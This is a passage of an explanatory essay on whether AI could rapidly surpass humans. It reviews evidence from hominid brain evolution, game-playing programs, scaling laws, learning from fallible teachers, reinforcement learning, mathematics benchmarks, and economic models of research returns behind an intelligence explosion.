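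He also argues from the brain's energy use that better processing must have made additional brain tissue more valuable to hominids. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy for muscles or the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. He admits that this gives no figure for how much ability a larger brain adds when its design stays the same.

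The timing also suggests to him that improvement did not become steadily harder. The step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from there to modern humans took about 1.8 million. One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger, so that evolution was working harder for the same gain. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably did, but argues that the benefit of each improvement can't have fallen too far. If a mutation gives its bearers a small advantage *s* in a population of *N*, it has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, which takes about

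2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

A mutation with a 3 per cent reproductive advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, and takes 875 generations to do so. If the advantage is a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06 per cent and the spread takes 87,500 generations, or about two million years. Improvements that weak would hardly have changed the brain since *Homo erectus*. But these figures are for reproductive advantage, and a tiny gain in ability could bring many more children if being even slightly cleverer than everyone else helped individuals win mates or beat rivals. Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection could have had this effect. An AI system working on a scientific problem would not get this extra benefit from a tiny gain in ability.

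His caveat is the observer-selection problem that Shulman and Bostrom raised. People can only look back on an evolution that succeeded. He compares evolution to a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, though each lock takes at least ten hours on average. The few who finish will have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, even if one normally takes ten hours and another a hundred, because anyone who spent long on a single lock ran out of time. The time evolution took on a very unlikely step is therefore weak evidence of how difficult that step was.

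Such steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. A few million years is a very short part of that history, so Yudkowsky concludes that the change from *Australopithecus* to modern humans was probably not one of them. The origin of life or of complex cells is a more plausible candidate. This defends his argument about the change from apes to people, but leaves open how hard it was for apes to evolve.

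In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the last stretch of evolution towards human intelligence was fast but denies that AI will repeat it. He argues that evolution was not steadily selecting for what people now value. A chimpanzee's success depends very little on making technology, doing science or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unused for a long time. Selection also acts on immediate benefits to individuals, who gain little from teaching others even when the group gains a great deal. When these abilities began to matter, they improved quickly. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to increase more smoothly.

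A reader of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* offered the analogy of a student who studies physics for years, then turns to abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. If we measure only skill at algebra, the student seems to make a sudden leap, but would have progressed more evenly by studying algebra from the start.

Ngo objects that developers may overlook simple improvements too. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critical book about them, in 1969. If an important idea is found late, it could benefit from a hardware overhang. Developers may also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other abilities follow. They would not then be selecting directly for what they want either. Ngo gave only a 30 per cent chance that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful change to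 their AI systems, and called his estimates very rough.

Christiano's reply is about how suddenly ability increases, and someone who accepts it can still expect AI to pass the human level. If he is right, chimpanzees are poor at science partly because they were never selected for it. The difference between chimpanzees and people is then weaker evidence about what a larger brain can do and about how hard it is to improve on one.

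## Whether machines slow down at the human level

Brains give only indirect evidence about what lies beyond the human level. But in a few narrow tasks, machines have already gone from the level of a weak human performer to better than the best humans. If something about the human level made further progress hard, their progress should have slowed as they approached it.

### From beginner to champion

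*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to above that of the best human players. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 800, and a program from 1957 seems to have played at roughly that level. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not establish which player is stronger overall. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, which no human had matched by 2020.

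Programs therefore gained about 2,100 points in 49 years, or 43 a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, another 656 points in 14 years, or 47 a year. On these figures, chess programs did not slow down at the human level. But the figures are rough, because the 1957 rating comes from a graph by Moravec whose sources AI Impacts could not find. Programs also earn their ratings largely against other programs, so a program's rating of 2902 may not mean quite the same as a person's.

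The time AI took to cross the human range was very different in other tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates more than 30 years. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 38 years, while *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives only three for recognising what is in a photograph. AI Impacts (2020) also reports about twenty years for the computer strategy game StarCraft, up to a high professional level.

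| Task | Entered the human range | Reached or passed the best humans | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| ImageNet pictures | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

Part of the difference comes from how hard people have worked to reach the top of each range. Millions of people play chess and some devote their lives to it, but nobody competes at labelling photographs. AI Impacts set the bottom of the ImageNet range using five volunteers, who got between 74 and 89 per cent of the pictures right with five guesses per picture. It set the top using one person who had studied the categories and got about 95 per cent right. If people had been labelling pictures professionally for a century, machines might have taken much longer than three years to cross the range.

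The starting dates are also uncertain. Early Go programs did not play in tournaments, so nobody rated them. Part of the evidence that Arthur Samuel's draughts program had reached beginner level by 1956 is that IBM's share price rose after the company showed the program to shareholders. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a similar difficulty in other fields, where researchers had compared some programs only with experts, not with average people or beginners. The end of a range can be unclear too. Chinook became draughts champion in 1994 after six drawn games, when the great player Marion Tinsley withdrew because of cancer.

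The answer also depends on how much of the human range one counts. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Five months later an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and in January 2017 another version won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. Go programs therefore took decades to get from beginner to good professional, but only about 15 months to get from there to a level nobody could beat. The longer period matters more for the extension premise, which starts from an average person. If general ability improved in the same way, the "soon after" in that premise could mean thirty years.

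### Learning without human games

The first versions of AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and trained entirely by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human examples partly because, as they write in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, these "may impose a ceiling" on a system that learns to copy them.

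The program's network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses them to explore promising continuations, with 1,600 simulations for each move during training. The search usually finds a stronger move than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays whole games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network to reduce

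(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) ln *p*(*a*),

where *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the result the network predicted, π(*a*) is the search's preference for move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the probability the network gave it. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large parameters.) The network thus learns to guess at once what the search had to work out. Because a network with better guesses guides a better search, the program can repeat the process from a higher level.

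AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred new ones. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict expert moves. That network always predicted human moves more accurately and played better at first, but the self-taught program was the stronger player within a day.

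This comparison supports the idea that imitating humans limits how strong a system can become, though human examples do no harm if the system can then learn from its own games. The version that won all 60 online games used human data and still became far stronger than any human player. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. Much of that strength came from search. Without search, the larger program's network was rated 3,055, slightly below the version that beat Fan. With five seconds of search per move, the rating rose to 5,185.

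In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Their program, AlphaZero, passed Stockfish, a leading chess program full of hand-written knowledge, after four hours of training. It won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. The method was general only in a limited sense, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

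Four hours also understates the effort. DeepMind generated AlphaZero's practice games on 5,000 specialised chips, so a single chip would have needed more than two years. How quickly AlphaZero improved depended on how much compute DeepMind could use at once, as well as on how good the method was.

### Playing strength and compute

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength in the game Hex grows with training compute. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The board can be any size, so an experimenter can make the game harder one row at a time. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved copies at many stages of training, and had the copies play one another. An existing program plays perfectly on these boards, so he could also compare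 the best copies with it.

On every board the results had the same shape. A network with very little compute plays at random. Above a certain amount, the best attainable rating rises by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it reaches perfect play and stops. In symbols, between the two flat stretches,

Elo = 500 × log₁₀(*C*) + a constant,

where *C* is the training compute and the constant depends on the board. A player with twice its opponent's compute has a lead of about 150 points and wins roughly two games in three. Jones points out that a very simple contest gives a similar result. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time. He suggests, with due caution, that training may amount to collecting strategies in proportion to compute.

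Search can replace some of the training. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute let a player reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search.

Strength rose smoothly, without the sudden jumps Jones had considered possible, which might have meant that a network had discovered some key insight. He did not mark the level of human players on his curves, but they show no slowdown anywhere before perfect play. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because strong people may play almost perfectly on the smallest boards, which would put the human level close to the limit of the game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

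The formula helps explain why a machine can take decades to cross the human range in one case and hours in another. Suppose it held for chess, where about 2,100 points separate a beginner from the best human. Covering that distance would take about 16,000 times as much compute, or 4.2 tenfold increases. A programmer who relied on computers doubling in speed every two years would wait 28 years, but a company that already owns the computers could get that increase within a single training run. Real chess programs also gained from better methods, so this is only an illustration. But it suggests that the time a machine spends in the human range depends less on the human level than on how fast people add compute and ideas.

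Unlike most work, all these games have exact rules and a clear result, and a program can generate unlimited practice for itself.

### What a model can learn from fallible teachers

Language models start by learning to predict what people wrote, but they can do better than the best of those people by averaging out the writers' mistakes.

A chess position might have five tempting moves, only one of them good. Suppose each player in the training data has a 40 per cent chance of finding the good move and otherwise picks one of the four bad moves at random, so each bad move has a 15 per cent chance. A model trained on many such games learns these frequencies. If it chooses moves at the same rates as the players, it also finds the good one 40 per cent of the time. But if it always chooses the most common move, it finds the good one every time.

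Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 the model chooses options at the frequencies it has learned, and close to 0 it nearly always takes the most probable one. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves that at a temperature of 1 such a model cannot beat its best teacher, because its expected score is the average of all its teachers' scores. The proof assumes that the teachers contribute equally and face the same situations. At a low temperature the model in effect takes a vote among its teachers, which can produce better choices than any one of them makes alone.

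They tested this with transformers trained to predict the next character in records of online chess games. The models never saw a board, and nobody told them the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300. At a temperature near zero, both played at around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions in each game where a typical player might blunder, but different players would blunder in different ways.

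A third model, trained on players up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger players' moves varied less, and think this is why. Voting cancels mistakes only if they are spread across different moves. Suppose that in the imaginary position 30 per cent of players choose the good move and 45 per cent choose the same bad one. A model that takes the most common move will then be wrong every time, which is worse than copying a player at random. If nobody knows which move is good, all five appear equally often and the vote contains no information.

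Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, did a similar experiment with facts. They invented people and places, simulated experts who each believed a different mixture of true and false statements about them, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. When each of 100 experts was right about 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

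A model can also outperform the people whose writing it is trained on in ways other than voting. If lawyers write mostly about law and doctors about medicine, a model that imitates both will be accurate on more subjects than either, even where most people share a misconception. A model can also combine what different people know. If one expert has written that a woman was born in a certain town, and another that the town is in Norway, the model may be able to infer which country she was born in when neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues treat these as separate mechanisms, and both need experts who know different things.

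Combining existing knowledge could lead to many discoveries, because a theorem may follow from two results that no mathematician has considered together. But it can reveal only what follows from things people have already written. For example, nobody can deduce the effect of an untested drug from a library that lacks the necessary measurements. Averaging is more limited still, and Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A system that learned only by imitation would therefore probably become somewhat better than the best people in each field, and much broader in its abilities, before its progress slowed.

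### Learning from answers that can be checked

Developers try to get past this limit with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Alan Chan and colleagues point out in their briefing *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that people may struggle to produce useful examples for a system already better than they are. People may still be able to check the system's answers.

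Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and succeeds twice. Training adjusts its parameters to make the steps in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. The model might then succeed in five of its next 16 attempts. If every attempt fails, training has no success to reinforce, and if every attempt succeeds, it has nothing to improve. The method therefore works best on problems the model can sometimes solve. A Go program that trains against itself always has such problems, because its opponent is exactly as strong as it is and one side wins every game. But a model working on a research problem may fail a million times in a row, which gives training no success to reinforce.

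Critics doubt that this training adds new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared language models before and after the training on mathematics, programming and problems involving pictures. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often solved more problems when given hundreds. They concluded that the training made models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce, and made them explore less.

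A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Training raises the chance to 90 per cent on seven of them and reduces it to zero on the other three. With one attempt at each problem, the original model solves 2 per cent of the problems on average and the trained model solves 63 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the original model solves over 99 per cent on average and the trained model solves only 70 per cent.

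One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right answer by luck. In a competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found correct solutions among the original models' attempts. Lucky guesses are also much less likely in programming. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. On that measure, the trained model kept its advantage in mathematics even with many attempts. Another language model checked the reasoning, so the result depends on that model's accuracy.

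Other researchers thought the training had been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original model failed however many attempts it had. It improved most where the original model had been weakest. This suggests that Yue and colleagues' finding applies to certain training runs and is not a general limit.

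The distinction between sharpening an old ability and adding a new one is also less clear than it sounds. A program that plays Go at random will produce a perfect game sooner or later, so AlphaGo Zero's ability was in a sense present before training. But with 250 legal moves at each turn, the chance of picking one particular sequence of 100 moves is about one in 10²⁴⁰. A program that does something so unlikely every time deserves to be credited with a new ability. AlphaGo Zero gained it in many small steps, each starting from moves that had only recently become likely. Whether language models can do the same depends on whether developers can supply a long enough series of problems, each slightly harder than the last.

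### Mathematics

Such training should work best in mathematics, where recent progress has been very fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

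The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI replaced the problem set in between. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and a correct solution gets no credit when the official answer is wrong. But corrections could hardly account for most of a rise from 5 per cent to nearly 100. In about 14 months, systems went from failing almost all of these problems to solving almost all of them, with no sign of a pause at the level of a professional mathematician. Hardly any mathematician could solve the whole set alone, since the problems come from many specialities.

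However, the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so a perfect score does not show that a system can find new mathematics. Open problems are a better test. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of them, and an online database records which ones have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten, but it had only found already published solutions. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved problem 728 more or less on their own, and he knew of no earlier solution.

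Results like this go beyond recombining opinions, since a proof is correct whether or not anyone has thought of it. But they don't show that AI is better at mathematics than the best people. Many Erdős problems have received little attention, so some remained open because nobody had tried hard to solve them. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and invent the concepts needed to answer them, and no program can mark that work right or wrong in a few seconds.

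### How much room is there above people?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that chess is a poor guide to most work. They think there are few real tasks in which people are so limited that AI could far outperform them. In many other tasks, they argue, some error is unavoidable because the world is partly random, and trained people already do almost as well as possible. For example, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

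A small calculation illustrates the claim about forecasting. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Suppose an event really has a 70 per cent chance. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A person who says 60 per cent expects 0.22, so greater intelligence could improve that person's expected score by at most 0.01.

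But that limit depends on what the forecaster knows. If an AI system has read every local newspaper and can reasonably put the chance at 95 per cent, its expected score is less than 0.05. Some of what looks random to a person could be predicted with more information. For some events nobody has that information yet, and there Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A gap that large should have been impossible if trained people were already close to the limit of what persuasion can do.

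Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their prediction was about people acting against their own interests, and that people who give to a charity may be glad they did. The study is also a preprint, and other groups need to repeat it. Their narrower prediction may still be right, but the result is evidence against the general idea behind it, that experienced professionals usually perform close to the best level possible. Canvassers and their employers could not tell how much better a canvasser could be until something outperformed them, and the same may be true of other professions.

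Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about how long it takes to find out whether an AI has succeeded. A developer can test a proof in seconds, and can measure how much someone donates at the end of a conversation, but in a field such as biology, training may have to wait for experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general.

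In work where feedback is slow or hard to interpret, a machine could stay in the human range for many years even if much better performance is possible. Someone testing a treatment for a slowly progressing disease may have to wait ten years to learn whether it worked. A system that runs a company gets clear evidence of how well it is doing perhaps once every few years, and by then nobody can tell which of its thousands of decisions were responsible for the result.

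## From better designers to an intelligence explosion

According to the amplification premise, once an AI system surpasses every person, superintelligence will follow soon after. Chalmers defended this premise by mathematical induction, a kind of proof that establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. He called the first superhuman AI AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ, and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ. AI₂ is then a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, and so on. The argument runs:

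1. If there is superhuman AI, there is an AI₁.
2. For every *n* above 0, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be superintelligence.

So, absent defeaters, if there is superhuman AI, there will be superintelligence.

Line 1 is true by definition. Line 3 holds if δ is a ratio, such as 10 per cent, because repeated gains of 10 per cent eventually exceed any multiple of human intelligence. The argument therefore depends mainly on line 2, which depends on the proportionality thesis. Here, the thesis is that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than its creator, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any its creator could.

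Chalmers shows how the thesis could fail with a series of gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, whose total never exceeds about 21 per cent. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good expected, but the series never reaches superintelligence.

Gains can also shrink without producing a ceiling. If the first improvement were 10 per cent and later ones were a half of that first gain, a third of it, a quarter of it and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but a hundredfold increase would take more than 10¹⁹ generations.

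Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his conclusion. He replied that designers who were 10 per cent more able would probably make breakthroughs that raised the next generation's ability by more than 10 per cent, and cited the difference between what Turing and an average person can design. That comparison covers one gap within the human range, so it is weak evidence about a long series of machines. He also pointed out that the thesis need only hold for one type of system over a hundred or so steps. The induction has no timescale, so to get "soon after" he added the premise that these systems would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

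Yudkowsky called the missing quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves by using its improved thinking to work on itself. He described three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain leads to a smaller one and progress dies away. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up economic growth as it takes over more of the world's work. In an explosion, each gain leads to a larger or quicker one. Economists who study research have an equation that can help tell these cases apart.

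### Research that speeds itself up

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research makes whole economies more productive. GovAI applies it to AI in the form

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

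Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom grows, so progress slows. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. A field can keep a steady growth rate only by hiring more people.

Full automation changes this, because better software then supplies more labour. Suppose that *A* measures how efficiently AI systems use chips when they run. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. The growth rate becomes

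growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β), where *c* = *k*^λ.

Each doubling of software quality now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is greater than 1, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates. If *r* equals 1, the growth rate stays constant. If *r* is less than 1, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

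Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also holds compute constant in its report *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and assumes that research labour is proportional to the level of software. This assumption is fairly natural when *A* measures inference efficiency, but less so when it measures training efficiency. More efficient training lets a developer build a more capable system with the same chips, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. GovAI also assumes proportionality for training efficiency, and calls that assumption "potentially questionable".

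### Ten times faster in 17 months

GovAI works through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three branches of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. For progress to become ten times as fast, *A* must double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times.

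GovAI takes 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, based on a recent estimate of how quickly better software reduces the compute needed for training. The next doublings take about 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. Rounding 8.5 up to nine doublings gives a total of

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The λ of 1.40 in this example is suspiciously high. Jones's model normally requires λ to be no more than 1, since researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way, but a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than 2.6 times as fast. If we reduce λ to 1 and lower β to keep *r* the same, each doubling takes about 82 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. But the calculation begins at today's pace, and a company that suddenly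 had millions of automated researchers might start much faster.

GovAI argues that there is a coherent path to a software-driven intelligence explosion, but does not predict that one will happen. Its authors, who include Alan Chan, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, think the existing evidence is consistent with this path and the stakes are high enough to justify preparing now. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. They are less sure about limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes such as training runs that take the same time however many researchers there are.

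### How researchers estimate the returns

The equation can be used to measure *r* from past progress. While progress is steady, *E*^λ/*A*^β stays constant, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software quality. Therefore *r* is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labour. If quality doubles three times while labour doubles twice, *r* is 1.5.

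Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They measured output using existing estimates of how quickly better software had reduced the compute needed for a given result. They measured input by counting the papers published in each field each year, using a database of scientific publications. (GovAI describes the measure as the number of different authors.) They then estimated λ and β using Bayesian statistics. GovAI reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 and the following 90 per cent intervals.

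| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |

All three central estimates of *r* are above 1, but two of the intervals include values below it. The value of *r* greatly affects how long repeated doublings take. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and *r* is exactly 1, nine doublings take about three years and four months. With GovAI's figures, they take 17 months. If *r* is 0.73, the bottom of the interval for computer vision, and β is 1, they take eight years, and the ninth doubling alone takes 20 months.

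Other estimates also vary widely. Forethought's estimate from computer vision is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. An earlier study of computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho gives 0.83. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes the evidence as inconclusive but recommends preparing for the possibility that returns are high enough. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

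### Three reasons to doubt the estimates

Counting papers or authors is a poor way to measure research effort. Ho and Whitfill note that the transformer uses "residual connections", which let signals skip parts of the network, and that this idea owed a lot to work in computer vision. A count of language research leaves that work out. If the number of uncounted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, labour grew less than measured and *r* is higher, while faster growth would make *r* lower. Counting every computer vision paper would not fix this, because most of them contributed nothing to language models.

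They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while software became about three times as efficient each year. They gave compute two thirds of the weight in research. If staff get the remaining third, *r* is about 0.96, just below the threshold instead of well above it. This method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so the true value may be higher.

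A second problem is that compute grew throughout the period. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the apparent improvement in software may be an effect of scale. Suppose that software quality appears to double three times while research labour doubles twice, but one of the three doublings happened only because training runs got bigger. The measured *r* would be 1.5, but the value relevant to a software-driven explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed, would be 1. Ho and Whitfill add that if researchers also need compute for experiments, and its supply stays fixed, all their estimates could fall below 1.

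The third difficulty is that the estimates measure efficiency, whereas Good and Chalmers were writing about ability. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of a system it already has. Ho and Whitfill point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. This could bias the result either way. If many mediocre researchers cannot replace a genius, gains in ability speed up research more than the model allows. But ability may also have improved much more slowly than efficiency, in which case the returns to research would be lower than they appear.

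### More researchers and more capable ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) deals with this problem by separating the two kinds of improvement. It divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on the tasks that AI can do. The tasks are complements, so more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.

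If efficiency improves but capability does not, the remaining human tasks limit progress. With *L* human researchers and a share α of the tasks automated, the most research a laboratory can do, even with unlimited compute, is equivalent to the work of

*L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

human researchers, where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited compute makes the laboratory at most six times as productive. If AI can do 90 per cent of them, the limit is about 370 times.

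If capability improves but efficiency does not, the laboratory has to spread the same compute over more tasks. AI can do more kinds of work, but the number of automated researchers stays the same, and a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain a constant growth rate while ideas get harder to find. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. It can happen even if people still do some research tasks, provided that their share shrinks quickly.

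Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth. One is based on how quickly the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science test has fallen, and the other three are based on training. Together they give growth of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold, while research labour grew by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely over the threshold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

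There is no list of all AI research tasks, so he estimates capability indirectly from METR's time horizon. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. He then uses the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks to estimate how much research work consists of short tasks and how much of long ones. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. If people were doing 10 per cent of the work, one doubling would leave them 4 per cent and the next 1.6 per cent. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

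Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

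The estimate for capability is less certain than its size suggests. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, and they may not be representative of the work in an AI laboratory. Choosing a research direction for the next two years, for example, differs from fixing a program in more than how long it takes. Tadepalli also assumes that within a single task, better work is equivalent to cheaper work. If a task requires an idea that only a few people in the world could have, the question of whether many mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one comes up again within that task.

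### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats the feedback as continuous, so even the smallest improvement immediately speeds up the next. With GovAI's figures, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only about 19 months. Software quality would become infinite at that point, about two months after progress reached ten times its present pace.

Ord does not believe that this would really happen, and he doubts that anyone else in the field does. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* he asks what it would take. (He also uses the letter *r*, but for the exponent in d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, which is 1 + λ − β in the notation used here. His exponent exceeds 1 in the same cases as λ/β does, but the two numbers usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.)

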